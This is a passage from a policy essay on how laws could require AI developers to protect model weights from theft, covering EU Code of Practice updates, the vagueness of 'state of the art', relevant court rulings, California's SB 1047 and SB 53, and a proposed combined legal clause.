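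The Commission will invite signatories to sign each new version of the Code, and they may withdraw from it at any time. An update that raises the level of security therefore needs the consent of the companies it is meant to constrain, a weakness that the chairs' emergency updates would have avoided. Article 55 of the AI Act still applies to a company that refuses, but a drafter who wants updates to bind should put them in the law itself or give an authority the power to issue them.

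### Punishing people under a moving duty

Many lawyers object to punishing a company for breaching a duty when nobody had written down what the duty required. Two developers could protect their weights equally well, and one could be fined because a thief happened to target it and a judge later decided that the law required stronger protection.

*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) takes the objection further, calling the meaning of "state of the art" vague "to the point of being circular" because it is unclear whether technical standards have to follow the state of the art or determine it. It is also unclear whether the phrase demands the greatest feasible precaution, and it offers no principled reason for stopping at any particular point. The circularity would be especially severe for model weights if a few developers wrote the standard, since they would be describing their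 own practice.

One reply is that courts accept imprecise rules for professionals who can take advice. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights found no violation in the conviction of a French supermarket manager for illegally selling medicines, although the legal definition of a medicine was general and French courts had applied it inconsistently. The Court expected people in business to take special care when assessing the risks of their work. A frontier developer, with its own lawyers and security engineers, can do this better than a supermarket manager. The Deutsche Wohnen ruling, which limits GDPR fines to intentional or negligent infringements, also offers some protection.

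Under two US federal appeals court rulings, a general duty can support a case about poor security, but an order that carries penalties for disobedience has to be specific. In 2015 one court let the Federal Trade Commission sue the hotel company Wyndham over its data security, although no regulation listed the measures Wyndham should have taken. In 2018 another court struck down the agency's order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required a reasonable security programme without telling the company what to do.

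These replies answer the objection for elementary failings. They are weaker where specialists disagree about a new defence, because advice cannot provide certainty that the experts lack. In those cases, a drafter can let the authority order specific improvements first and allow fines only if the developer disobeys. A developer could then wait for an order before improving anything, so the law should still allow immediate fines for falling below a published minimum.

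### Bills and proposed agreements

The Code of Practice already uses the named-attacker design for weights. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, came close to it. The bill would have required "reasonable" protections appropriate to the risk, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats", well-resourced intruders who stay in a network for a long time. It didn't specify the intruders' budget or team size, so a court would have had to decide how capable an intruder the developer should have planned for.

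California's SB 53, which the state adopted in 2025, relies on disclosure. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights. The duty changes when a developer rewrites its framework. A company knows what it has promised, which avoids much of the uncertainty, but a cautious company can promise little. A drafter could combine disclosure with any of the four designs.

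International proposals have so far concentrated on monitoring. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes an initiative led by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The EU supports it, but the US government opposes international regulation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 24 November) reported that the EU was looking towards a global deal after the American midterm elections. A body that can only monitor could publish its findings on weight security, but it would need a further power, as in the fourth design, to change what companies must do.

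### A combined clause

The designs fail in different ways, so a drafter can use one to cover for another. The numbers in this draft are placeholders.

1. A developer shall protect the weights of a covered model so that the attackers described in Annex A, using the best tools then obtainable, would be unlikely to steal them.
2. The Authority shall set the minimum results that this protection must achieve and shall revise them at least every 12 months.
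3. Developers shall achieve the revised results within 90 days, or sooner if the Authority declares an emergency.
4. For each year in which the Authority makes no revision, the attackers' budget in Annex A rises by half.
5. The Authority may extend a deadline once, by up to 60 days, if the developer reduces access to the weights in the meantime.
6. The Authority may fine a developer that does not achieve the minimum results. If a developer breaches only paragraph 1, the Authority may order specific improvements and fine the developer if it disobeys.

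A new defence that appeared just after a revision would become part of the minimum within about 15 months, compared with 12 years in emissions law. Under paragraph 4, a budget of €1 million would rise to €2.25 million if the authority missed two reviews in a row, so developers would have a reason to press for one. In emissions law, a late review usually saves operators money.

The draft would also cover the earlier example of a chip flaw that takes 18 months to fix. The authority could declare an emergency and give developers ten days to move their weights off the affected chips. With the one extension, a developer would have at most 70 days. A developer that could not find enough other chips in that time would have to take the model offline for more than a year.

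The developer's government would then face the same pressure that kept the Ilva steelworks open. A national parliament could pass a special law for the developer, as Italy's did for Ilva. One government could not rewrite an international agreement alone, but it could decline to enforce it. The other parties would need their own right to inspect the developer's security, and an agreed response if its government did not enforce the agreement.
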